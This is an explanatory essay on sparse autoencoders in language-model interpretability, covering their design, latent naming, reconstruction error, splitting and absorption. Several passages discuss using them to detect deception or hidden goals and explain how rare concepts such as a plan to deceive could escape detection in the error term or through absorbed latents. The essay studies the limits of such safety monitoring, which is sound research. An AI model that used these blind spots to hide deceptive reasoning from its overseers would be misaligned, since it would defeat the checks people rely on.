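# When known flaws in sparse autoencoders matter and when they do not

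## What a sparse autoencoder is and what people ask of it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, as a short list of active units. People can often name what a unit responds to, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or errors in computer code. This makes SAEs appealing, because the numbers inside a language model come without labels. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained models work internally, have built many SAEs since 2023 and documented many flaws in them. An SAE loses part of the information it rewrites, it divides concepts in odd ways, and simpler methods beat it on several tasks. Some of these flaws make SAEs unsuitable for certain uses but barely affect others.

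### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a long vector of numbers for each one. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, this vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. An activation is the model's vector at one layer for one token. Each layer also contains simple units called neurons, whose outputs feed into the total.

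Early attempts to interpret such models neuron by neuron went badly. In a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) found a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so someone who sees it activate learns very little about the input. The standard explanation became superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. A 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 directions at exact right angles to one another, but far more at nearly right angles. If a model gives each concept one of these directions, each neuron helps represent many concepts, and the concepts interfere only slightly as long as few occur together.

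Neurons can also mix concepts without superposition, because mixing can lower the model's loss. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with one on-off neuron and four equally common kinds of input, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires on only one kind, the model predicts that kind's token correctly and splits its prediction evenly among the other three tokens for the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires on two kinds, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.7. This was one reason the team stopped trying to train models with clean neurons and began trying to separate the concepts in models that were already trained.

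Some researchers have recently challenged the case against neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known mixed neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to a model's output and found that a single neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But SAEs grew out of the older view, and their design makes sense only if you know that view.

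On that view, a concept is a direction in the space of activations. How far an activation points along the direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding more of the direction pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept. A whole activation is then roughly a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by its strength. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others. If it holds, the task is to recover the directions and the strengths from the activations alone. There are many more strengths to recover than there are numbers in an activation, so the task is feasible only because nearly all the strengths on any one token are zero.

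### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation x and computes a list of strengths z, with one entry for each unit of the SAE. These units are its latents. The decoder turns z back into an approximation of the activation, x̂:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are matrices of learned weights, b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets, and σ is a simple function that sets most entries to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one latent, and the full set of columns is the dictionary. There are many more latents than there are numbers in x. Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small over billions of activations:

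loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · sparsity

The squared distance penalizes reconstruction error, the sparsity term penalizes active latents, and λ sets how much weight sparsity gets relative to reconstruction. Training uses no labels, and the loss does not measure whether the latents are meaningful. Researchers hope that describing an activation accurately with few latents will also produce a description that people can understand.

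SAE variants differ mainly in σ and the sparsity term. Early ones used ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone, and an L1 penalty, which is the sum of all the strengths. L1 is easy to train with, but it penalises the size of a strength as well as its presence. Suppose a concept has strength s, and a single latent with a direction of length one represents it with strength z. Training minimises (s − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = s − λ/2. The SAE therefore underestimates the strength of every concept it finds, an effect known as shrinkage. Training can also reduce the penalty by making all the strengths tiny and the decoder's directions correspondingly long, so developers fix the directions' length or include it in the penalty.

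*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses TopK SAEs, which drop the penalty. They keep the k largest entries on each token and set the rest to zero. This lets researchers directly set L0, the average number of latents active on a token. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU SAEs, which give each latent its own threshold θ. Entries below θ become zero, and entries above it pass through unchanged. The loss penalizes the number of active latents, regardless of their size. The thresholds are awkward to train because moving one slightly usually changes nothing, so the method estimates the effect of a move from entries close to θ.

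Suppose four latents have values of 5.0, 2.0, 0.3 and −1.0 on some token before σ is applied, and the 0.3 is noise. ReLU keeps the noise. Lowering every offset by 0.3 removes it but also reduces the real strengths to 4.7 and 1.7. TopK with k = 2 and JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 both remove the noise and leave 5.0 and 2.0 unchanged. On the next token, TopK again keeps exactly two latents, however simple or complex the text, while JumpReLU keeps however many exceed 0.5. On Google's Gemma 2 9B model, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK at equal sparsity, and often slightly better. Barez and colleagues caution that gains on this measure do not reliably carry over to practical tasks.

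### One token from start to finish

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained the best-known SAEs, described in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The largest had about 34 million latents. When Claude reads "the Golden Gate Bridge" in a sentence about San Francisco, its middle layer produces an activation for the last token of that phrase. The SAE's encoder computes a value for each latent from this activation, and almost all the values are zero. On an average token, fewer than 300 latents are active. For this token, one active latent fires on references to the bridge, and others may concern bridges in general, tourist sights or grammar. The decoder multiplies each active latent's direction by its value and adds up the results to produce the reconstruction.

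The reconstruction x̂ never exactly matches the activation x, and the difference, x − x̂, is called the error term. Templeton and colleagues report that their SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in Claude's activations, which leaves up to 35% in the error term, where there are no latents to label. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the latents never fired over a sample of ten million tokens, leaving about 12 million that did.

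### How latents get their names

Training produces numbered latents, and with millions of them no team can name them by hand, so a language model does most of the naming. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic method. Researchers collect texts on which a latent fires strongly and texts on which it does not, show both to a language model, and ask what the strong ones have in common. The answer becomes the latent's name. To score the name, they have a model label further texts for the named concept and measure how well the labels match the latent's firings. Templeton and colleagues used a finer scale for their showcase latents. Claude 3 Opus rated about a thousand firings of each latent from 0 (text unrelated to the name) to 3 (a clean match).

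A latent's name can score well even when it is inaccurate. Gao and colleagues describe a neuron from earlier work that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covered every use of "stop" still scored well, because the test barely penalized explanations that were too broad. Names based only on a latent's strongest firings may also not fit its weaker ones. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind, point out that averaging scores over the whole dictionary can make it look better than it is, because a latent that fires constantly with no clear meaning counts the same as a clear one that almost never fires.

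### Six guarantees

"Is this a good SAE?" is too vague to answer. Users rely on at least six different properties:

- Precision is the share of a latent's firings in which its named concept is present. When the Golden Gate latent fires strongly, the text nearly always refers to the bridge; when it fires weakly, the text may be about another San Francisco landmark.
- Sensitivity is the share of a concept's occurrences on which its latent fires. The Golden Gate latent fired strongly on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in Japanese, Russian, Greek and several other languages.
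- Completeness means that every concept relevant to the question has some latent or group of latents. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them.
- Behaviour preservation means that the model acts the same when the SAE's reconstruction takes the place of its activation. When Gao and colleagues made this swap in GPT-4, its predictions fell to the level of a model trained with 10% of the computing power.
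- Causal effect means that changing a latent changes the model's behaviour in the way its name suggests. With the Golden Gate latent held at ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.
- Stability means that retraining the SAE yields the same latents. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half survive a change of random seed, the arbitrary starting point of training.

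Precision and sensitivity depend on the name given to a latent as well as on the latent itself. Gao and colleagues also explained latents by short word patterns. One latent fired on 97% of the text that matched its pattern, but only 56% of its firings matched the pattern. With the pattern as its name, the latent has high sensitivity and mediocre precision, and the name may need fixing rather than the latent. Sensitivity is harder to measure than precision because a latent's firings are easy to collect, while a fair sample of every text that involves a concept is hard to collect. Templeton and colleagues offered their Wikipedia test only as a basic check.

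Completeness depends heavily on dictionary size. In the same work, a dictionary was more likely than not to have a latent for a concept once the concept's frequency in the training text reached roughly one over the number of working latents. By that rule, a dictionary needs around a billion working latents before it is likely to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. But the definition also allows a group of latents to represent a concept. Latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" could together identify New York City, so a missing latent does not prove that the information is missing.

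Finding out what activates a latent and finding out what it does take separate experiments. One of Templeton and colleagues' latents fired on bugs in Python, C and Scheme but not on a misspelling in ordinary English, which shows only what kind of input activates it. To test for a causal effect, they forced its activation up on correct code, and Claude produced an error message for a bug that was not there. When they forced the activation far down on code with a real bug, Claude predicted the output that the corrected code would have given. Barez and colleagues would ask three questions about any such latent: whether removing it removes the concept from the model's responses, whether switching it on alone is enough to produce the behaviour, and whether its effects stay within the named concept.

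### What people use SAEs for

Some users start with a concept already in mind. They may want to detect it, for instance to flag prompts that ask for help with a crime. Or they may want to steer the model, which means changing its output by adding to or editing its activations as it runs. The same edits can suppress knowledge, such as knowledge useful for making biological weapons. Both tasks have strong alternatives to SAEs. For detection, the usual one is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on activations with labelled examples of the concept. For steering, asking for the desired behaviour in the prompt is often enough.

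Others do not know which concepts they are looking for. A social scientist with thousands of headlines may want to learn which properties correlate with high readership, and an SAE can supply candidates that nobody had thought of. Peng and colleagues' main argument is that SAEs are weak tools for acting on known concepts but strong tools for discovering unknown ones.

Auditors ask a similar question about the model itself when they want to know what causes a particular answer or a strange habit. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude the text *John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels* and looked for the latents that did most to make "sad" more likely than "happy" as the next word. The top two were latents for wanting to be alone and for sadness, which suggests that Claude had partly inferred John's mood by the middle layer and was still using what he had said.

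The most demanding use of a sparse autoencoder is to show that a danger is absent, such as showing that a model has no hidden goal or that no thought of deceiving the user influenced an answer. The evidence is then a latent that does not activate or a search that finds nothing.

This last use inspired much of the early excitement. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models (2023)* closed with the hope of "enumerative safety", in which a complete list of what a model represents would support a guarantee against behaviour such as deception. A year later Templeton and colleagues showed that the method worked on a commercial model and found latents related to deception, power-seeking and bioweapons, though they warned against reading much into this, since a model can represent deception without deceiving anyone. In March 2025 Smith and colleagues announced that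 Google DeepMind's interpretability team was deprioritising fundamental research on SAEs. They had reasoned that if SAEs were very promising, they should already be useful for something, and had tried them on detecting harmful intent, where linear probes did better. Parallel studies of steering and removing knowledge had also been disappointing. The team kept SAEs in its toolkit and still hoped they would help debug mysterious model behaviour. By December 2026 Anthropic's team had also shifted, from the long-term aim of fully understanding models towards nearer-term safety work, as Lindsey (2026) describes in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

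SAEs are used for jobs with different requirements, and a flaw matters only if it breaks a guarantee that the job needs. The missing latents for some London boroughs are a failure of completeness. They make no difference to someone who wants to steer Claude towards the Golden Gate Bridge and has that latent, but they prevent anyone from using the SAE to show that Claude has no concept of a certain borough. A social scientist can tolerate latents that change with every retraining if fresh data confirm the pattern that a latent suggested, but a monitoring team whose alarms depend on particular latents has to find and test them again each time.

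## Reconstruction error: what the autoencoder leaves out

The error term e is the difference between an activation x and its reconstruction x̂, so x = x̂ + e. No latent describes e, so someone who reads only the latents will miss anything the model stores there. How much this matters depends on what e contains and whether the user's method discards e.

### Measuring the error

The commonest measure is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU:

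FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activation and E means an average over tokens. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and an SAE that always returned the average activation would score 1. The Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs scored at most 0.35.

The other common test measures how much the model's loss rises when researchers replace x with x̂ at one layer. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Many papers convert the rise into a percentage of "loss recovered" by comparing it with the rise from setting the activation to zero. This makes weak SAEs look better than they are. Suppose the model's normal loss is 2, zeroing the activation raises it to 13, and the reconstruction raises it to 3. The SAE has recovered 10 of the 11 points, or 91%, yet a language model with a loss of 3 is far worse than one with a loss of 2. Gao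 and colleagues preferred to translate the loss into training compute, which is where their 10% figure for GPT-4 comes from. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that some studies set the activation to its average instead of zero, so percentages from different papers may not be comparable.

When only the size of the dictionary changes, squared error and the rise in loss move together, and Gao and colleagues found a clean power law between them. The link is weaker across different kinds of SAE. *ReSAE* (2026) removed a linearly predictable part of the activations of Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, before training SAEs on the rest. These SAEs explained less variance than ordinary ones but raised the loss less when they replaced activations at several layers at once. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026)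 compared six SAEs at the same point in Gemma-3 1B and measured how well the effects of latents, when combined, explain the model's behaviour. In that comparison, FVU had almost no correlation with the errors in these explanations (between −0.11 and 0.03).

### How a good score can hide a missing concept

Both measures are averages over tokens, so rare concepts barely affect them. Suppose a concept occurs on 1 token in 100,000 and, when present, its component along the concept's direction has 10% of the activation's length. FVU uses squared lengths, so losing the concept adds about 0.1² = 0.01 to the error on the tokens where it occurs. Averaged over all tokens, that is 0.01 × 0.00001, or one ten-millionth. If an SAE that represents the concept perfectly has an FVU of 0.3, an otherwise identical SAE that misses it entirely would have an FVU of 0.3000001.

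The loss test is little better at detecting that a rare concept is missing. If the concept appears on one token in 100,000 and missing it adds 5 to the model's loss on each of those tokens, the average loss rises by only 0.00005. A plan to deceive the user could easily be this rare in ordinary text. The SAE's training loss is also an average over tokens, so training puts almost no pressure on the SAE to learn a latent for such a concept.

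FVU also weights directions by their variance, which can be a badly wrong measure of how much they matter. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment that split concept vectors into two components. The first combined directions that strongly influence which words the model later produces, and it held only about 6 to 7% of the variance. When the researchers swapped this component for the corresponding part of another concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping the remaining component, which held over 90% of the variance, had this effect in 5% of trials. The experiment did not measure how much of the influential component an SAE's reconstruction loses, and Shi and colleagues know of no replication. But it shows that an error of a few per cent could in principle contain most of what drives a particular answer.

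### When one direction dominates

Variance can mislead in the other direction too. Many language models produce massive activations, which are enormous values in a few dimensions at a few token positions, often the first. They attract the model's attention to those tokens and carry little information about the text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the middle layers of ten models and found that a single direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. Call its share w₁. The reported score is then a weighted average:

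FVU = w₁ · FVU(large direction) + (1 − w₁) · FVU(everything else)

SAEs reconstruct the large direction almost perfectly, so it adds almost nothing to the total FVU. The FVU for everything else is therefore about 1/(1 − w₁) times the reported figure, where w₁ is the large direction's share of the variance. In GPT-2, w₁ is 0.97, which makes it about 33 times the reported figure. In the worst case, Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside the large direction.

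Massive activations also corrupt the latents. Let p be the large direction and q a direction at right angles to it. An SAE can write 100p with one latent that points along p. It can also use two latents, one halfway between p and q and the other halfway between p and −q, which contribute 50p + 50q and 50p − 50q. The q parts cancel, so the reconstruction is equally good. TopK training doesn't penalize large strengths, so it can settle on either arrangement, or on one with dozens of latents, depending on the random seed. If a researcher switches off one of the two latents to see what it does, nothing cancels the other's large q part. The model's predictions get worse, which makes the latent look important even though it stands for no concept.

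This happens often enough to make unreliable the standard procedure of ranking latents by how much the loss rises when each one is set to zero. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 latents on this ranking had no match in an SAE trained from another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 random latents. Adding a penalty on the size of the latents' strengths raised the share of the top 50 that recurred from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction, which supports the explanation.

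Delisle and Tan's repair is to subtract the large direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top latents that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% and reduced error outside the large direction by up to 34%. For an existing SAE, excluding from the ranking any latents that point partly along the large direction gives similar gains in reproducibility without retraining.

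Not every SAE has this problem. In Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, two widely used public collections for the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, the FVU outside the large direction is only 2 to 5% higher than the reported figure. In the newer Gemma Scope 2, it is typically about double the reported figure. In Qwen Scope, it is typically about 99 times as high, but nearly all of the gap disappears when tokens with extreme activations are excluded, as Qwen Scope's developers did in training. Anyone who quotes an FVU should check w₁ first.

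### What the error contains

In 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that e harms a model's predictions more than random noise of the same size. Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 with SAE reconstructions, and then with random points at the same distance from the original activations. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, measured by both loss and KL divergence, which is how far one set of probabilities is from another. The SAEs seemed to be leaving out information that the model particularly needed.

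Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, also found that SAE errors do more damage than random changes of the same size, but they traced most of the gap to how Gurnee chose the random changes. Those changes were equally likely to point in any direction, whereas real activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. A random change therefore goes mostly in directions that the model rarely uses. Lee and Heimersheim instead moved activations along the difference between two random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations. These changes did about as much damage as SAE errors of the same size, although the match varied by layer. The early alarm about uniquely bad errors was therefore mostly a product of an unrealistic baseline, but SAE errors are still much more harmful than the random changes Gurnee used.

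In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) asked whether the error has structure. They fitted a linear map from x to e on 150,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and tested it on 97,000 others. The map explained 15% to 72% of the variance in e, depending on the SAE. A linear prediction of the error's squared length explained 70% to 95% of the variance in that length. Large SAEs also mostly failed on the same tokens as small ones. An SAE's errors are therefore systematic, and in principle one could flag the tokens it is likely to reconstruct poorly.

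The predictable part of the error shrinks as dictionaries grow, and Engels and colleagues think it includes concepts that the SAE has not yet learned. The unpredictable part stayed roughly constant in the middle layers when they increased the dictionary's size at a fixed L0. A new SAE trained on the unpredictable part reconstructed its target less well than one trained on the predictable part, and its latents were harder to interpret. Yet both parts damaged the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size. Shi and colleagues warn against the popular summary that "about half" of the error is predictable. The published scores average over the coordinates of the error vector e without weighting them by variance, and a linear prediction does not identify any concept.

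Larger dictionaries may not eliminate the error. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) with the formula FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 · n^(−0.317), where n is the number of latents. By this formula, going from 16,000 latents to a million cuts the FVU from about 0.31 to 0.22, and no dictionary gets below 0.186. That floor is extrapolated from a particular family of SAEs, so it does not prove that the remaining error is irreducible.

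Another change to training, restricting the data to one domain, can reduce the error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 9B only on clinical text. Within that domain, these SAEs left a smaller error than Gemma Scope's general SAEs, and less of it was linearly predictable. This fits the idea that the predictable part includes concepts that a general dictionary has no room for.

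Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained finished SAEs for another 25 million tokens with an added penalty for changing the model's output. This reduced the extra loss from inserting the SAE by 20–50%. An adjustment far too small to teach the SAE many new concepts achieved more than half of this reduction, and combining different repairs helped little. Some of the damage therefore seems to come from a simple, shared distortion rather than from missing concepts. Tests of the latents gave mixed results after the repair, so lower loss did not reliably mean better latents.

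### A certificate for predictive behaviour

The replacement test gives a measured number for a sample of text. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, turned it into a bound on the loss of the original model M over all text from the same source:

R(M) ≤ R(h_G) + ε_loss + Δη

R stands for expected loss, in bits per token. The argument has two steps and then a correction for limited data.

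ε_loss is the average absolute difference in loss between the original model and a copy in which the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the activation at one layer. The original's expected loss can therefore exceed the copy's by at most ε_loss.

Second, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal run the SAE on separate calibration text and collect every latent that ranks among the k strongest on any input. This pool is G, and h_G is the altered model restricted to latents in G. The restriction changes nothing on new text whose k strongest latents all belong to G. η is the probability that at least one of the k falls outside G, and Δ is the most that the loss can then change. Ordinary log loss has no upper limit, so they mix the model's predictions half and half with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, which caps the loss and makes Δ about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B.

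The certificate replaces these expected values with estimates from N held-out sequences of 32 tokens, plus a safety margin that shrinks as N grows. For an SAE at layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, the terms are 6.21 + 0.92 + 17 × 0.0029, or about 7.17 bits. With 10,000 sequences, the margin raises this to 7.92 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call a certificate informative if it is below the loss of a uniform guess, which is 16.97 bits for this model. They also computed a stricter certificate that adds a penalty for the number of different pools of the same size that the calibration text might have produced.

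All three models passed, even on the stricter version. The table gives the results, in bits per token, at the first tested sample size where that happened.

| Model | Sequences | Model's own loss | Loss of h_G | Certificate | Stricter certificate | Uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2,000 | 7.19 | 7.39 | 9.18 | 13.96 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 3,008 | 5.94 | 6.41 | 8.34 | 16.91 | 17.97 |
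| Llama-3-8B | 5,008 | 5.30 | 6.21 | 8.24 | 16.46 | 16.97 |

The choice of layer made a big difference in Llama. SAEs at layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 could not pass with any amount of data, because the three measured terms alone added up to more bits than a uniform guess (26.3 bits at layer 4). SAEs at layers 20, 24, 28 and 30 passed the stricter version, with 450,000 sequences needed at layer 20 and 10,000 at layer 30. The later SAEs reconstructed activations more faithfully, and the remaining layers of the model amplified their errors less. GPT-2 showed no comparable pattern, so later layers are not better as a general rule. The tests forced every SAE to keep only its k strongest latents, whether or not it was trained that way, which may account for some of the damage in Llama's early layers.

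An SAE can pass the certificate's test and still often change the model's top prediction. With the layer 20 SAE in place, Llama's first choice of next token matched the original model's only 36% of the time, and even at layer 30 it matched only 67% of the time. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal point out that testing the original model directly gives a tighter bound on its loss. The certificate is useful as a test of the SAE, but ε_loss already captures most of the same information.

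The certificate covers average predictive behaviour on text like the test data, so it can miss rare concepts, which barely affect the average. If an SAE missed a concept on 1 token in 100,000 and each miss added the full 17 bits of loss, ε_loss would rise by only 0.00017 bits. The η term would not detect these misses either, since it counts active latents not seen on the calibration text, and a concept with no latent activates nothing. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also make no claim about what the latents mean, and an SAE could preserve the model's predictions even if nobody could interpret its latents.

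### Where the error does harm

The error matters most when a method discards it. Running the model on x̂ means studying a different and usually worse model, and a linear probe trained on x̂ can use only what survived the reconstruction. The same problem affects attempts to explain an answer through latents alone. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a preliminary forum study of Gemma 2 2B, examined how the model chooses between singular and plural verbs. Removing the error terms from the residual stream did far more damage than removing them from the other parts of each layer. Some of that damage may occur because x̂ is an unfamiliar input for later layers, but the errors also seem to contain information about the particular sentence. Copying in error terms from a prompt that called for the other verb form shifted the model's choice towards that form.

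Reconstruction error weakens claims that a concept is absent even more. If no deception latent fires, the concept may be absent, or it may be in the reconstruction error, e. A small average error is not enough to tell which, and the inputs that worry a safety team may have the largest errors. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) found that out-of-distribution inputs, which differ in kind from the training data, often had larger reconstruction errors than familiar ones.

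Edits that restore the error term e largely avoid the problem. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the usual set-up, which computes e once on the original input, holds it fixed, and gives the model x̂ + e. With no edit, the model's output is identical to the original. Changing one latent's strength from z to z′ makes the activation x + (z′ − z)d, where d is that latent's direction. This formula doesn't contain the reconstruction x̂, so an SAE with a large error can still supply a good direction for steering. Suppressing a concept is harder because any trace of it in e remains.

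The error also does little harm when the SAE only suggests hypotheses and someone tests them on fresh data. The social scientist studying headlines may miss a property that the SAE failed to represent, but the FVU does not affect whether a property that passes the test is real.

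## Split, absorbed and unstable latents

An SAE that reconstructed every activation perfectly could still have misleading latents. Training rewards short descriptions, and the shortest description of an activation is often not the one a person would give. The learned description also depends on the number of latents and the random seed.

### Splitting and the choice of dictionary size

When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, a latent from the smaller one often splits into several narrower latents. Bricken and colleagues, who first described this, saw a latent for base64, a scheme for writing data as text, become three in a larger SAE: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a Gemma Scope SAE with one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for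 those that start with a capital "L". Such splitting does limited harm, because a user who wants all the "L" words can find both latents and combine them. Similarly, a concept that lies along a curve, such as the day of the week, can take several latents to cover.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested some researchers' hope that a large enough dictionary would find the model's true concepts. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no unit divides into smaller meaningful ones.

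One test of completeness was to add latents from a larger GPT-2 SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the new latent held information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it got worse, the latent duplicated information the smaller SAE already had. New information usually came from latents whose directions had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). When the dictionary grew from 768 to 1,536 latents, 657 of the larger SAE's latents had no close match in the smaller one, including one that fired on the phrase "make sure".

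Larger dictionaries therefore find new concepts, but they also combine old ones into single latents. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough, and a blue square activates two of them. A dictionary with nine latents can give every combination its own latent, so a blue square activates only one. The sparsity term favours the larger dictionary, although it carries no more information than the smaller one.

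Leask and colleagues looked for such fusions by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. It split the latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time. But the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so it left out much of what distinguishes one latent from another. The split also doesn't show whether GPT-2 represents Einstein as one thing or as several.

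The best-supported conclusion is that no single dictionary size is right for every purpose. Smaller dictionaries miss concepts and larger ones combine them, so Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes on the task at hand. If someone counted latents to find out how many kinds of fraud a model distinguishes, the result would depend partly on the size of the dictionary.

### Why training favours absorption

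In absorption, a general latent fails to activate on certain inputs because a more specific latent represents the general feature there instead. This is worse than ordinary splitting because the general latent still looks intact.

Let a be the direction for "starts with S" and b the direction for "snake", both of length one and at right angles. Most S words have the activation a, and the token "snake" has the activation a + b. With the dictionary {a, b}, "snake" uses two latents, each with strength 1, for a total of 2. With the dictionary {a, (a + b)/√2}, it uses only the second latent, with strength √2 (about 1.41). Both dictionaries reconstruct every token perfectly, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty whether the loss counts active latents or adds up their strengths, so training pushes the SAE toward it. TopK SAEs have no such penalty, but absorption frees one of their k active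 latents to represent something else.

The encoder has to switch the S latent off for "snake" and leave it on for other S words. It can do this by measuring how far each activation points along a − b:

(a − b) · a = 1

(a − b) · (a + b) = 0

The S latent's decoder direction is still a. Anyone who inspects that direction, or the texts on which the latent fires, will see a clean "starts with S" latent and no sign that it fails to fire on "snake".

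Training can reach this solution in small steps. Chanin and colleagues proved that if the snake latent replaces a fraction δ of the S latent's contribution on "snake", the sparsity penalty falls as δ rises from 0 to 1, while the reconstruction stays perfect. If every decoder direction has length one, the two latents' total strength on "snake" is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), and falls steadily from 2 to 1.41.

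The argument depends on "snake" never occurring without "starts with S". Chanin and colleagues tested it on artificial data containing four concepts. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only alongside a more general one, the SAE absorbed the general concept into the specific concept's latent. Weaker absorption appeared even when the specific concept occurred on its own 5% of the time. Varying the strength of the general concept also produced partial absorption, in which the general latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1 on some inputs containing both concepts and not at all on others.

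### Absorption in language models

Chanin and colleagues found a clear case of absorption at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. Latent 6510 of a Gemma Scope SAE fires on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", where latent 1085 fires instead. Latent 1085's direction is about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction. Removing latent 1085 hurt the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than removing any other latent. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the S component from latent 1085's direction, so the model relied on that component.

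To measure how common absorption is, they trained a linear probe for each letter and looked for tokens that the probe classified correctly but for which none of the SAE's latents for that letter activated. They counted a token as absorbed if another latent pointed slightly along the probe's direction and clearly had the largest effect on the model's spelling. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and its rate rose with wider dictionaries and lower L0. In a later test with the same method, a standard SAE with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40 absorbed 49% of the tokens that the probe classified correctly.

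This measure probably misses some absorption because it ignores cases where several latents share the general latent's role or where the general latent still fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the first letter to another token's position. But first letters may be an extreme case, since each covers thousands of words, any of which could have its own latent. These results therefore don't show that a latent for harmful intent would also miss half of its cases.

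Changing L0 does not solve the problem. SAEs with a low L0 tended to have first-letter latents with high precision and low sensitivity, and SAEs with a high L0 tended to have the reverse. None of them matched the linear probes.

Strong sparsity can also make specific concepts disappear into a general latent. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, call this absorption too, although it is nearly the opposite of what Chanin and colleagues describe. Suppose k fruits are active at once, and each fruit's direction is a shared fruit direction plus a private part of length α. If the loss charges λ for every active latent, separate latents cost λk and leave no error. A single fruit latent costs λ but loses the private parts, which adds an error of α²k. The single latent is cheaper once λ exceeds

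α²k / (k − 1)

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two active fruits and 0.33 for four. If only one fruit is active, the shared latent is never the more efficient option. The formula predicted the switch well in simulations. Zhang and colleagues also found the expected pattern across families of related words in SAEs for the small model Pythia-160m. They developed the measure used in that test after their preregistered one turned out to depend mainly on family size, but they then confirmed the result on new families.

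### Direct measurements of sensitivity

First-letter tests cover only one kind of concept. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) devised a test for any latent that fires often enough. They showed a language model 15 texts on which a latent fired, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of these activated the latent. The test doesn't use a name for the latent, so a bad name cannot lower the score.

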